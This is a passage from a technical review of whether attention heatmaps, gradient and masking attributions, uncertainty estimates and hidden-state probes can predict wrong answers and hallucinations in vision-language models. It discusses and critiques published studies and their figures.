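Relevance propagation starts from the output and passes the score back through the layers, dividing it at each step among the inputs that produced it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf adapted the idea in 2021 to transformers that process images and text together. Their method multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the score with respect to that weight, drops the negative products and averages over the $H$ heads. It keeps a table $R$ of how relevant each position is to each other position, which begins with every position relevant only to itself, and updates it at every layer:

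$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\Big(0,\; A^{h}\odot\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^{h}}\Big) \qquad\qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. An attention sink with a weight of 0.4 and a gradient of zero adds nothing, while a dog patch with a weight of 0.1 and a gradient of 3 adds 0.3. After the last layer, the row of $R$ for the position that produced "Yes" is the heatmap.

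Agreement between two of these heatmaps isn't much reassurance, because several gradient methods are strongly related and some are equivalent under certain conditions, according to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The heatmaps can also locate objects poorly when used on VLMs. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* checked whether the brightest point of the map for an object word fell inside the box annotators had drawn around the object. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it did 25% of the time with a relative of Grad-CAM and 66% of the time with another gradient-based method.

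### Masking and Shapley values

Masking tests remove parts of an input to measure how much a model's output depends on them. For example, a VLM might give "Yes" a probability of 0.95 when shown a photograph of a dog on a leash. Greying out only the dog could lower that probability to 0.80, greying out only the leash to 0.93, and greying out both to 0.30.

Deleting one region at a time understates how much the answer depends on each, because the leash is good evidence of a dog and can stand in for it. Deleting the dog lowers the probability by only 0.15, and deleting the leash lowers it by only 0.02. The opposite test keeps one region and removes the other. Compared with showing neither region, showing only the dog raises the probability by 0.63, to 0.93, and showing only the leash raises it by 0.50, to 0.80.

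Shapley values average over these possibilities. The dog adds 0.63 when it comes first and 0.15 when the leash is already there, so its value is 0.39. The leash adds 0.50 and 0.02, so its value is 0.26. Together they make 0.65, which is exactly the drop from 0.95 to 0.30. For $n$ regions or tokens, the Shapley value of number $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\text{val}(S\cup\{j\}) - \text{val}(S)\big]$$

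where $S$ runs over all the sets that leave out $j$, and $\text{val}(S)$ is the model's output when only $S$ is visible. Parcalabescu and Frank approximate it from $2n+1$ subsets chosen at random, or 81 for forty tokens.

A failure predictor based on these tests would treat a small drop in probability as a warning. If "Yes" had stayed at 0.90 with both the dog and the leash hidden, the answer would have come from the food bowl, or from the model's expectations about photographs of gardens. One weakness of masking is that a photograph with grey holes in it is an odd input. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* cautions against comparing only the full image with no image, because the probability of a word can rise and then fall as more of the picture appears.

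### Reliance on the image

Parcalabescu and Frank used Shapley values to measure how much a model relies on text rather than on the image. They add up the sizes of the values for the text tokens and for the image patches, and take the text's share:

$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{\text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{\text{text}}|\phi_j| + \sum_{\text{image}}|\phi_j|}$$

Their 2022 study covered six older models, including CLIP and LXMERT, most of which score how well a caption fits an image rather than write text. One of the tests, VALSE, pairs each image with a correct caption and a foil, which is a copy with one phrase wrong. A high text share was not a warning sign of errors, though it should have been if models went wrong by ignoring the picture. Across individual examples, the correlation between text share and accuracy was about 0.02 for most models and tasks, and in rare cases reached 0.12.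 LXMERT's accuracy at counting small numbers was 69% but fell to 43% on a version meant to catch models that favour small numbers, while its text share only went from 47.3% to 46.4%.

Parcalabescu and Frank wanted a measure that doesn't depend on performance, so this was a good result for them. It is weaker evidence against using attributions to predict errors than it looks. Sampling subsets adds noise to each example's score. That noise averages out over a dataset, but the correlation uses the individual scores, so the noise pulls it towards zero. T-SHAP also ignores the sign of each contribution, so a patch that counts against the caption raises the image's share as much as one that supports it.

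Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended the measure to models that generate text by averaging each input's share of the contributions over all the words of the answer. They tested four VLMs of 7 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024, mostly on 100 examples per dataset. Text accounted for 85–97% of the contributions when the models answered questions about photographs. That text includes the question, so the high share doesn't show that the models barely used the image. In the 2022 study, LXMERT got 31% of visual questions right without the image and 8% without the text, which mainly shows that a model needs the question to answer it. The 2024 study reports accuracy and text share for whole datasets but doesn't use the share to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

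It did find that the image's share was 1 to 30 percentage points higher when the models explained their answers than when they gave them. A heatmap computed for the explanation may therefore misrepresent what the answer depended on.

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues use a cruder test of reliance on the image, comparing an object word's logit with the right photograph and with other photographs. It works much better than T-SHAP, with an average AUROC of 0.82. The test scores one word at a time, keeps the sign of the change and doesn't alter the text, and any of these differences could explain why it succeeds where T-SHAP doesn't. Wen and colleagues' CADMP detector hides only the most attended part of the image, which seems to be less informative.

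### Reliance on the right objects

A model can depend heavily on the image and still depend on the wrong part of it. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, tested for this with GQA, a dataset whose annotations list the objects needed to answer most of its questions. Their models take an image as a list of detected objects, which makes it easy to remove some. Each model answered every question three times, with all the objects, with only the relevant ones and with only the irrelevant ones. An answer counts as faithfully and plausibly grounded if

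$$\hat{a}_{\text{all}} = \hat{a}_{\text{relevant}} \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{a}_{\text{all}} \neq \hat{a}_{\text{irrelevant}}$$

The second condition is meant to catch models that ignore the image, because their answers never change when the image changes. The definition doesn't require an answer to be correct, so a wrong answer can be well grounded.

Reich and colleagues measured this for ten versions of pre-2024 models and found that between 23% and 36% of the answers were grounded. Grounded answers were right more often than the others in all ten cases, by 4 to 16 percentage points. For MMN, a modular model, 79% of the grounded answers were right, against 64% of the others. For UpDn, an older model with a single attention step, the figures were 62% and 57%.

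The relationship is real over many thousands of answers, but it predicts failure poorly. Flagging all of MMN's ungrounded answers would catch 82% of its errors but also flag 68% of its right answers. With ties counted as half, MMN's AUROC is 0.57, and the range across the ten models is 0.52 to 0.58. Most right answers aren't grounded by this definition, since a model can often guess correctly from the question or from other objects in the scene.

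Guessing should work less well when the usual answers no longer fit. Reich and colleagues also tested this, by retraining several models on a smaller version of GQA that has an ordinary test set and a shifted one, where learned associations between questions and answers help less. The table gives the share of right answers, calculated from the ratios of right to wrong answers they report.

| Model | Ordinary test, grounded | Ordinary test, other | Shifted test, grounded | Shifted test, other |
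|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 57% | 53% | 44% | 30% |
| MMN | 66% | 53% | 55% | 36% |
| VLR | 66% | 52% | 68% | 51% |

The gap for UpDn grows from about 5 points to 13. The shift barely affects VLR, a symbolic model that relies little on learned shortcuts. This fits well with the argument that using the right evidence matters most when a model can't answer correctly without it.

The test needs a list of the relevant objects, though, so nobody could run it on a new photograph. Even in GQA the list can be wrong. For a question about the colour of a football team's shirts, it may include only one player, so the teammates count as "irrelevant" even though they are wearing the same shirt. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) stresses that the measurement means little unless the relevant objects are identified correctly.

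A run-time version would have to replace the annotations with an attribution map, and one of Reich and colleagues' checks gave discouraging results for that approach. They ranked the objects in each image by their importance to UpDn and scored how well the top of the ranking matched the relevant objects. With attention, the match was 61% for grounded answers and 27% for the rest. Leaving out one object at a time gave 30% and 16%, and Grad-CAM gave 10% and 9%. Attention, supposedly only a routing weight, therefore separated the two groups best, while Grad-CAM, the gradient method, hardly separated them. UpDn is a far easier case than a VLM with a thousand heads, because it has one attention step over a short list of objects. Still, the result means a gradient map isn't automatically a better guide to dependence than an attention map.

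### Stability under guided masking

In *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019) use the attribution map to decide which parts of the input to change, rather than judging the map itself. They then measure whether the answer stays the same.

Their reasoning is that a trustworthy answer should hold for similar inputs. An image has so many pixels that random changes would mostly hit ones that don't matter, so the method concentrates on those that do. It computes an attribution $A_j$ for every input feature $x_j$ and picks features to reset to the baseline with probability

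$$P(x_j) = \frac{|A_j/x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k/x_k|}$$

Dividing a feature's attribution by its value $x_j$ gives an estimate of how sensitive the output is to that feature. The method then generates a set of altered inputs, and the confidence is the share that keep the original label. In one example, the classifier still labels a photograph of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat, as a yawl after the pixels with the strongest attributions are removed. With a printed banana sticker in the picture, the classifier labels it "banana", and removing the strongest pixels often changes the label back to "yawl". Jha and colleagues observe that wrong answers of this kind tend to depend on a small, concentrated set of features.

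They tested the metric on image classifiers. For a classifier trained on handwritten digits, confidence was above 0.85 on 70% of ordinary digits, but on only 19% of pictures of clothing and 26% of pictures from a third dataset, notMNIST. Any digit label for a picture of clothing is wrong, so a cut-off at 0.85 would catch 81% of the errors on clothing, but it would also flag 30% of the ordinary digits. Confidence was also low for most of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with adversarial stickers. Better attributions helped somewhat. A Shapley-based method did slightly better than integrated gradients, and both did better than plain gradients.

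These experiments compare normal inputs with strange or sabotaged ones, so they don't show that the metric separates right from wrong answers on ordinary photographs, which is what a VLM user needs. *MM-SHAP* and the grounding study at least score ordinary answers. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes the metric as a possible run-time guard, but assumes that the attributions accurately represent each input's contribution, and that assumption would need to be justified. It also expects a system to need a separate guard for its surroundings. The metric is for classification, so it could be applied to a "Yes" or "No" answer but not directly to a caption.

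Few studies seem to have directly tested whether gradient or masking attributions predict errors in current VLMs. The closest recent gradient result is for text-only language models. *Grad Detect* (2026) computes a gradient for each layer and measures its similarity to reference gradients for different kinds of answer. A classifier then uses these similarities to predict whether the answer is correct. Across eleven models, it did 3 to 8 percentage points better than scores based on the model's confidence, and more than 97% of the useful signal was in the last five layers. This is good evidence that gradients contain information about errors. But the method uses similarities per layer, not a heatmap, so the result doesn't show that the location of highlighted image regions would help predict errors.

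### Explanations of errors that someone has already found

EAGLE, the method in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, is among the most careful ways of attributing a VLM's words to parts of an image. It cuts the image into 64 irregular regions and ranks them by a greedy search. Each step adds the region that most increases the sum of two scores: the probability of the words being explained when only the selected regions are visible, and one minus their probability when only the rest of the image is. The first score is high when the selected regions are enough to produce the words, and the second is high when the model is unlikely to produce them without those regions. Ranking all 64 regions takes 2,080 evaluations, or about 3 to 13 minutes per explanation. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the brightest point on EAGLE's map fell inside the correct object's box 81% of the time, well above the rate for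 gradient methods.

The same study applied EAGLE to wrong answers on RePOPE, the corrected version of the POPE questions. When a model had wrongly answered "Yes", EAGLE computed the attribution for "No", then removed regions until the answer changed. With at most a tenth of the regions removed, it fixed more than twice the share of errors that the best earlier method did. In one case, a surfboard led LLaVA-1.5 to report a snowboard. In another, InternVL3.5 missed a spoon lying partly under a fork, and found it once the head of the fork was removed.

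These measurements cover many errors and support EAGLE as a diagnostic tool. They don't show that it can predict failures, because the experiment starts from answers already known to be wrong. On a yes-or-no question, one could search for the smallest change that reverses any answer and treat easily reversed answers as risky. That would work only if right answers were harder to reverse than wrong ones, and the experiment didn't test right answers.

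Another recent method traces answers back further, to the training data. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, call it MOSAIC. It first trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the VLM's hidden states as combinations of a few active features, such as one for medicine bottles. It then estimates how much each training example affected the answer. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the model's loss on training example $i$, $g_\star$ the gradient on the new case, and $C$ an estimate of the curvature of the loss, the influence is

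$$I_i = -\,g_\star^\top C^{-1} g_i$$

Finally, MOSAIC divides this influence among the features and locates each feature's part in the words and image regions of the training example.

Yao and colleagues tested the features that MOSAIC picks out over many answers from small Qwen and Gemma models. On GQA with Gemma, removing the 256 most influential features changed 38% of the answers, while removing the 256 most active ones changed 8%, so the features MOSAIC picks out matter to the output. Removing the image reversed much of the ranking of training examples, with correlations between −0.80 and −0.56, but left the ranking of features fairly similar.

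Yao and colleagues' evidence for a difference between right and wrong answers is two illustrated GQA questions. In the one the model got right, the influential training examples and features match the relevant part of the picture, while in the other they concentrate on something conspicuous that is associated with the mistaken answer. Two chosen cases can't show how often wrong answers have this pattern, or how often right answers have it too. The paper leaves the analysis of hallucinations to future work.

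## The case that where a model looks says little about whether it is right

A VLM asked for the name on a small street sign may attend to the sign but misread the letters. A heatmap of its attention would look reassuring even though the answer was wrong. Researchers who doubt that attention predicts failure accept that it carries visual information to the answer. But they argue that many errors happen after the information arrives, or because the information was poor to begin with, so attention looks much the same for right and wrong answers.

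### Attending to the evidence and answering wrongly

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, tested this on questions about text in photographs, receipts and documents. For every layer, they compared the attention on patches inside and outside a hand-drawn box around the part of the image that contains the answer. In the deeper layers, patches inside the box received far more attention, whether the model's answer was right or wrong. In one wrong answer, the model attended to the evidence but connected "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in its training text. In other cases it attended to the evidence but declined to answer or gave only part of the answer.

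This comparison is between patches, though, not between right and wrong answers. Attention to the evidence could be somewhat weaker when the model is wrong and still be much stronger than attention to the rest of the image. Liu and colleagues never test whether the size of this difference predicts errors. *ConFoThinking* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in models that give the coordinates of a region. When the coordinates are wrong, attention in the middle layers is still stronger on the true region than on the one the model gives.

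Layers differ in how well their attention locates the evidence, so Liu and colleagues scored each one on 100 questions. The score was an AUROC over patches, which is the chance that a random patch overlapping the evidence box gets more attention than a random patch outside it. They kept the 10% of layers with the highest average AUROC. In LLaVA-1.5-7B these were layers 14, 15, 17 and 19, which averaged 0.92, compared with 0.84 for all 32 layers. In Gemma 3 4B the selected layers averaged 0.80, compared with 0.65 for all layers. These figures measure how well attention locates the evidence, so they aren't comparable with an AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

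If a model has found the evidence but isn't using it, pointing to it might help. Liu and colleagues averaged the maps from the selected layers, smoothed out isolated bright patches, and used the result to darken the rest of the image. With the smoothed attention $e$ scaled from 0 to 1, each pixel becomes

$$\text{new pixel} = \big(0.5 + 0.5\,e\big)\times\text{old pixel}$$

so the most attended region keeps its brightness and an ignored region loses half of it. The model then answers from the altered image. Over eight models and four datasets, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by 5.7 percentage points on average. The largest gain was 11.1 points, from 38.5% to 49.6%, in LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

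That largest gain isn't evidence about LLaVA-NeXT's own attention. Extracting attention from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models used too much memory, so Liu and colleagues highlighted the images for those models with maps from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The four models that used their own maps gained 4.6 to 6.5 points. The prompt for highlighted images also added an instruction to use only words from the picture, which alone could raise exact matches on questions whose answers are printed in the image. In a separate test, prompting changed accuracy very little, but that prompt only asked the model to focus on the relevant evidence. Even if highlighting caused the whole gain, it reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's error rate only from about 27% to 22%, so most of the errors remained.

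### What the attended patches contain

A similar problem arises with captions. When a model hallucinates an object, the image has no correct region for it to attend to, so its attention falls on something else.

Wang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images. When the model wrote an object's name, attention to the text dominated in layers 3 to 19, and attention to the image dominated in layers 20 to 27. Average attention to the image in those later layers was about the same for real and hallucinated objects. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) also found no significant reduction in this model's attention to the image for hallucinations, averaging over all layers and heads for 1,000 faithful and 1,000 hallucinated samples.

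Other studies did find a difference in attention. *AdaIAT* (2026) compares 22,015 real object words with 9,473 hallucinated ones and reports that the real ones typically drew 1 to 1.5 times as much attention to the image. Jiang and colleagues also found a difference using their SVAR score, but in layers 5 to 18. Both results are compatible with equal attention in layers 20 to 27, because the *AdaIAT* ratio varies and can be as low as 1, and the SVAR difference was in earlier layers. Wang and colleagues' finding is therefore good evidence against using the amount of attention in a later-layer heatmap to judge whether an object is real, but it doesn't rule out a difference earlier in the model.

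They then looked at what the attended patches contain. When the model correctly wrote "suitcase", the logit lens decoded the most attended patches as "suit" or "lug", which are pieces of fitting words. When it hallucinated a cell phone, its attention was on a blurry patch of ground, which didn't decode to anything like a phone. Wang and colleagues turned this into an automatic test, the Logit-Lens Consistency Check:

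1. Average each generated word's total attention to the image over layers 20 to 27, and treat the word as an object if the average exceeds 0.15.
2. Find the three image patches with the most attention in those layers.
3. Apply the logit lens to each patch's hidden state and take the highest-scoring word.
4. Compare these words with the generated one, using WordNet, a database of word meanings, or another similarity measure. If none has a similarity above 0.8, flag the object as hallucinated.

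The check needs no training. About 79% of the words it flagged were hallucinated, and it caught about 80% of the hallucinated words. The F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.79, compared with 0.68 for SVAR on captions produced the same way. This supports the view that what a patch contains matters more than how much attention it gets, but the result comes from a single model with one set of cut-offs. The check would also miss some errors. If the model mistakes a stuffed toy for a dog, the patch may well decode to "dog" and match the wrong word in the caption.

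To find out where hallucinations come from, Wang and colleagues covered the most attended patches and had the model describe the image again. Sometimes the hallucinated object disappeared, as with a "bowl" that the model had named because of a round, ceramic-looking area. They call this visual uncertainty. In other cases the object stayed and the attention moved elsewhere, as when the model put a microwave in a kitchen that didn't have one. They attribute these errors to a contextual prior, meaning the model's bias toward objects typical of a scene. The first kind was about twice as common as the second. This ratio is only approximate evidence about causes, because any change to an image can alter the description enough to remove a word.

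Wang and colleagues also use covering the attended patches to correct flagged words of the first kind. For the second kind, they add the patch's decoded content to the scores for the next word. Together, these corrections cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with a hallucinated object from 49.8% to 26.8%. On a second benchmark, the model's descriptions covered at least as many of the objects present as they did without the corrections.

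Liu and colleagues improved answers by emphasizing the attended region, which contained the answer. Wang and colleagues improved captions by hiding the attended region, which contained the source of the mistake. A person looking only at the heatmaps couldn't tell which treatment an image needed.

*Beyond Attention Imbalance* (2026) finds a related split among wrong answers on POPE. In some, the model attends to the correct region but misreads it, while in others it attends mostly to a dense cluster of irrelevant patches. The attention map can be sharply concentrated in both cases, so a rule that accepts answers with sharp maps would accept both kinds of error.

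### Sharpness and correctness

Mann and colleagues tested that rule directly. Their pipeline, the VLM Reliability Probe, computes several signals for each answer and compares each signal with whether the answer was right. They applied it to LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is a second account of the same study, published in June, a month after the first.

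For each layer, they average attention over all heads and answer tokens, then describe the resulting map with two numbers, spatial entropy and component count. Spatial entropy is the entropy of the patch weights, which is 0 if a single patch has all the attention and about 6.4 if 576 patches share it equally. The component count is the number of separate regions formed by the patches that hold the top 30% of the attention, minus one. Patches that share an edge belong to the same region. One compact region gives a count of 0, and four scattered regions give 3.

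Over 3,090 questions, correctness had almost no correlation with spatial entropy (−0.012, 95% CI −0.047 to 0.024) or the component count (0.001, 95% CI −0.034 to 0.036). If sharp attention were a sign of a right answer, both measures should be lower for right answers. The confidence intervals make even a weak linear relationship across the pooled questions unlikely.

On 1,000 adversarial POPE questions, Mann and colleagues also compared these numbers with other failure predictors:

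| AUROC on POPE | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial entropy and component count | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Truth margin | 0.722 | 0.701 | 0.634 |
| Self-consistency, ten samples | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Hidden-state probe, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The sharpness measures were no better than guessing, while self-consistency and the hidden-state probes did much better. When all ten sampled answers agreed, the answer was right 91% of the time. The model's own probability scored surprisingly low, which conflicts with Wen and colleagues' finding that plain output entropy is a strong baseline on POPE.

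Perhaps sharpness is a poor summary of attention. To test this, Mann and colleagues trained classifiers on 11 features of the attention maps, including their entropy and fragmentation, and got 52–55% accuracy, close to chance. They then gave a neural network all 18,432 patch weights from LLaVA's 32 layers, and it reached an AUROC of 0.725 on POPE. Attention maps therefore contain information about errors, but it lies in detailed patterns that a person wouldn't see in a heatmap.

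### Why attention can be necessary and still not mark errors

Mann and colleagues also masked the 30% of patches with the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. They conclude that the models need the attended patches, even though the sharpness of attention has no relation to correctness. They report no control with randomly chosen patches, and masking those might also have lowered accuracy. The result therefore shows that the attended patches matter to some answers, but not that they matter more than the rest of the image.

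The two findings are compatible because they concern different comparisons. Masking compares a model's answers with and without some information, while predicting errors requires a difference between the right and wrong answers that the intact model gives. Suppose a model attends to the relevant street sign on 95% of the questions it answers correctly and on 95% of those it gets wrong. Covering the signs would make many of its right answers wrong, but knowing that it attended to the sign would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

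A model may attend to the right region and still answer wrongly because the image patches there contain too little detail. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, sorted questions from TextVQA, a dataset about text in photographs, by the size of the text that contains the answer. LLaVA-1.5 got 51% right when the text covered at least 5% of the image and 39% when it covered less than 0.5%. To remove patches that draw attention whatever the question is, they divided each attention map by the model's map for a generic request to describe the image. The corrected attention was about equally strong on the right region for right and wrong answers. When they also gave the model an enlarged crop of that region, accuracy on the smallest text rose to 70%, because the model could now read text it had already been attending to.

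Other errors happen even when the evidence is easy to see. Mann and colleagues examined 100 of LLaVA's failures on POPE and found that in about 15%, attention formed one compact region on the relevant object. In one case, the model attended only to a chair but answered "No" when asked whether there was a chair. They also found scattered attention, with a spatial entropy above 4.5, in about 22% of right answers, such as the answer to "Is this a rainy day?", which a model can judge from the general look of a photograph. POPE only asks whether objects are present, so this example must come from another dataset. These cases show that both kinds of mismatch exist, but not that attention is uninformative. Showing that would also require knowing how often attention is compact when answers are right, or how often it is scattered when they are wrong.

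### How far the VLM Reliability Probe's results go

The near-zero correlations come from a mixture of 1,000 POPE questions, 90 open-ended questions and 2,000 questions about counting and spatial relations, and good attention should look different for each type. If a model is asked to count the baseball players in a picture of three, its attention should form three regions. LLaVA's did in one such case, but it still answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92. A component count of 2 is a good sign for that kind of question but might be a bad one when the question is about a single dog. If sharp attention went with right answers on half of the questions and with wrong answers on the other half, the overall correlation would be about zero. Mann and colleagues explain the result this way, saying that the signal points in opposite directions for different types of question. A monitor could still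 use such a signal, because the type of each question is known.

The separate results for POPE partly answer this objection, since sharpness didn't help predict correctness there either. But even within POPE, a model that correctly answers "Yes" has an object to attend to, while one that correctly answers "No" often has none, so its attention might reasonably be spread out. Scoring the model's "Yes" and "No" answers separately would be a fairer test, and the split wouldn't require knowing which answers are right.

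Averaging over heads also loses information. If one head attends only to the dog and another only to its leash, their average has two regions and looks less focused than either. Mann and colleagues partly address this by repeating the analysis with the heads that contribute most to the output. The best combination of attention features then explained 0.8% of the variation in correctness for LLaVA, 0.7% for Qwen2-VL and 8% for PaliGemma. They treat all three as near zero, but 8% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, compared with 0.43 for self-consistency, their strongest behavioural signal. The 8% is inflated because it is the maximum over several attempts, but it isn't negligible.

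The network with an AUROC of 0.725 also used head-averaged maps, and it was trained on at most 1,000 questions. The DHCP detector, which kept the heads separate and was trained on over 300,000 questions, caught 86% of LLaVA's errors on similar questions. Part of the gap between attention and hidden states in the Reliability Probe may therefore come from how little data the attention network had to learn from.

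Some of the study's other figures also need care. The truth margin at layer $\ell$ is

$$\text{margin}_\ell = s_\ell(c) - \max_{w \neq c} s_\ell(w)$$

where $s_\ell(w)$ is the logit-lens score of word $w$ and $c$ is the first word of the correct answer. Anyone who can compute this already knows the correct answer, so it can't serve as a failure predictor in a running system. At the last layer it's circular for one-word answers, because the margin is positive exactly when the model's top-scoring word is the right one. The truth margin can help researchers find the layers where right and wrong answers diverge, but it doesn't belong in a ranking of predictors.

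The hidden-state probes don't have this problem, but their highest scores are based on few errors. Mann and colleagues set aside a fifth of the data for testing, which would be 200 of the 1,000 POPE questions. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on POPE was 87.4%, so its probe's AUROC of 0.971 depends on about 25 wrong answers. On VQAv2, a collection of general questions about photographs, and on TextVQA, the probes' AUROC was lower, between 0.72 and 0.85, and the model's own probability beat them in three of six comparisons.

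In the June paper by Mann and colleagues, the probes' scores on the 90 open-ended questions (0.956, 0.738 and 0.971) match their POPE scores to three decimals. Three such matches are very unlikely to occur by chance, and the May paper gives 0.834 for PaliGemma on the same open-ended questions, so the June figures look like a copying error. In the May paper's text, disabling any single neuron in LLaVA changed accuracy by at most half a point, but a figure caption gives an average drop of 30.1% for such tests. Both papers also describe LLaVA's internal signal of its own reliability as a fragile bottleneck, because disabling five neurons together lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%, a difference of four answers out of 200.

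These points make the exact size of the hidden-state probes' advantage uncertain, but sharpness is still not a sign of a right answer on POPE, where three quite different models gave the same result.

### The reply from the attention side

Researchers who use attention to detect errors can accept the result about sharpness, because most of their detectors measure something else. SVAR measures the amount of attention on the image, and Wen and colleagues' drift profile measures how the map changes between layers. Mann and colleagues do track sharpness. They found that attention in LLaVA sharpens abruptly at layer 2, hardly changes for about 28 layers and spreads out again at the end, and they infer that the later maps are left over from much earlier perception. But they don't test whether these changes differ between right and wrong answers. Attention can also move while its sharpness stays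 constant. In the same model, Liu and colleagues were best able to locate the evidence in layers 14 to 19, and Wang and colleagues saw attention to the image rise after layer 20.

How attention changes over the course of an answer may also matter. *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) tracks models' attention to the image as they reason step by step. In right answers, this attention starts high and soon settles at a low level, while in wrong answers it declines more slowly and stays higher in the later stages. Adding up attention over the whole answer could miss this pattern or even make wrong answers look more reliable.

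The sharpness of attention may predict errors better for captions than for questions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, compared attention for real and hallucinated objects in COCO captions, mostly from LLaVA-1.5-7B. Attention had higher entropy on average for hallucinated objects (p < 0.01). They also measured how far each head's map departs from the average of all the heads, and found that heads tended to disagree more on words the model was less sure of. Averaging over heads would hide this pattern. The entropies for real and hallucinated objects could still overlap a great deal, so the difference in averages doesn't establish how many errors entropy would catch. Nguyen and colleagues' dispersion score, which combines entropy with the attention on compact regions, is better evidence, with an AUROC of 0.86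 for the same model's captions.

The most direct reply is that sharpness ignores where attention falls, which is what a heatmap shows. *VAttnPO* (2026), which introduces a training method for VLMs, tests location separately. It uses the model's attention for the correct answer as a reference map and measures how far the attention in each sampled response is from that map. On average, the attention in wrong responses was farther from the map than the attention in right ones. Shuffling the map's patches, which preserves its sharpness but destroys its layout, almost eliminated this difference. Sharpness therefore can't explain the relation between location and correctness.

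*Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) found the same for visual puzzles such as paper folding and mental rotation, where the answer options are pictures. Over 200 puzzles, attention to the correct option correlated with answering correctly at 0.34. Correcting for patches that draw attention regardless of the question raised this to 0.41, almost as high as the correlation for self-consistency in the Reliability Probe, though on a very different task. Even on the quarter of puzzles where the models attended most to the correct option, their accuracy was well below the human level of about 80%. Sinha and colleagues conclude that attending to the right place is necessary but not sufficient for answering correctly.

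Both measurements depend on the correct answer, so neither can flag errors in a running system. The puzzle results suggest that a program could instead measure how strongly attention favours the chosen option, which doesn't require an answer key. When the model was right, the option it chose got more attention than the others, 0.24 against 0.16, but when it was wrong, its chosen option got about as much attention as the correct one. Sinha and colleagues don't report how well this measure would separate right answers from wrong ones.

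## The case for uncertainty estimates and hidden-state probes

A VLM asked whether an image shows a dog may mistake a stuffed toy for one and still have a reassuring heatmap. But it may give "Yes" a probability of only 0.6, or answer "No" in three tries out of ten. Researchers who prefer uncertainty estimates argue that these numbers are more direct evidence of whether the answer is wrong, because they measure how close the model came to a different answer.

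Probes use a model's hidden states, which combine what it has computed from the picture and the question, while attention weights describe one step of that computation. If an error leaves any trace inside the model, a classifier with access to the hidden states has a better chance of finding it than a person with a heatmap. But a model can be wrong without coming close to choosing another answer, and then there may be little for either uncertainty estimates or probes to measure.

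### Five ways to measure uncertainty

The cheapest estimate is the probability that the model gave its own answer. For an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens to an input $x$, this is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

If "golden" had a probability of 0.6 and "retriever" then had 0.9, the probability of the answer is their product, 0.54. Long answers get low values just because they are long, so many studies use the geometric mean over the tokens instead, which is about 0.73 here. Entropy uses the probabilities of all the tokens $v$ the model could have produced at each step, $-\sum_v P(v)\log P(v)$, averaged over the answer. For a one-word answer, a split of 0.9 to 0.1 between "Yes" and "No" gives an entropy of 0.33, and an even split gives 0.69.

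Self-consistency needs no probabilities. For $K$ sampled answers $a^{(k)}$, of which $A^*$ is the most common, it is

$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[a^{(k)} = A^*\big]$$

Suppose we ask a model ten times what a cat is lying on, and it answers "a sofa" four times, "a couch" three times, "a bed" twice and "a rug" once. Comparing the exact words gives a consistency of only 0.4, although seven of the answers mean the same thing.

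Semantic entropy corrects this by grouping answers by meaning. In the version that *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes, a second language model judges whether each of two answers implies the other. "A sofa" and "a couch" do, so they share a cluster. "A sofa" implies "furniture" but not the reverse, so those two would stay apart. If $p_c$ is the share of the answers in cluster $c$, then

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

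The shares for the cat are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives 0.80. Without the grouping, the entropy would be 1.28.

It's also possible to ask the model. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, show a VLM its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and compute

$$P_{\text{self}} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, with the rest on other words, the self-reported confidence is 0.75.

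A hidden-state probe learns from examples. In its simplest form, it multiplies each entry of a hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

With $h = (0.5, -0.5)$, $w = (1, -2)$ and $b = -0.5$, the sum is 1 and the risk is 0.73. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, and researchers fit the weights to answers they have marked right or wrong.

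| Method | Access it needs | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | Output probabilities | Almost none |
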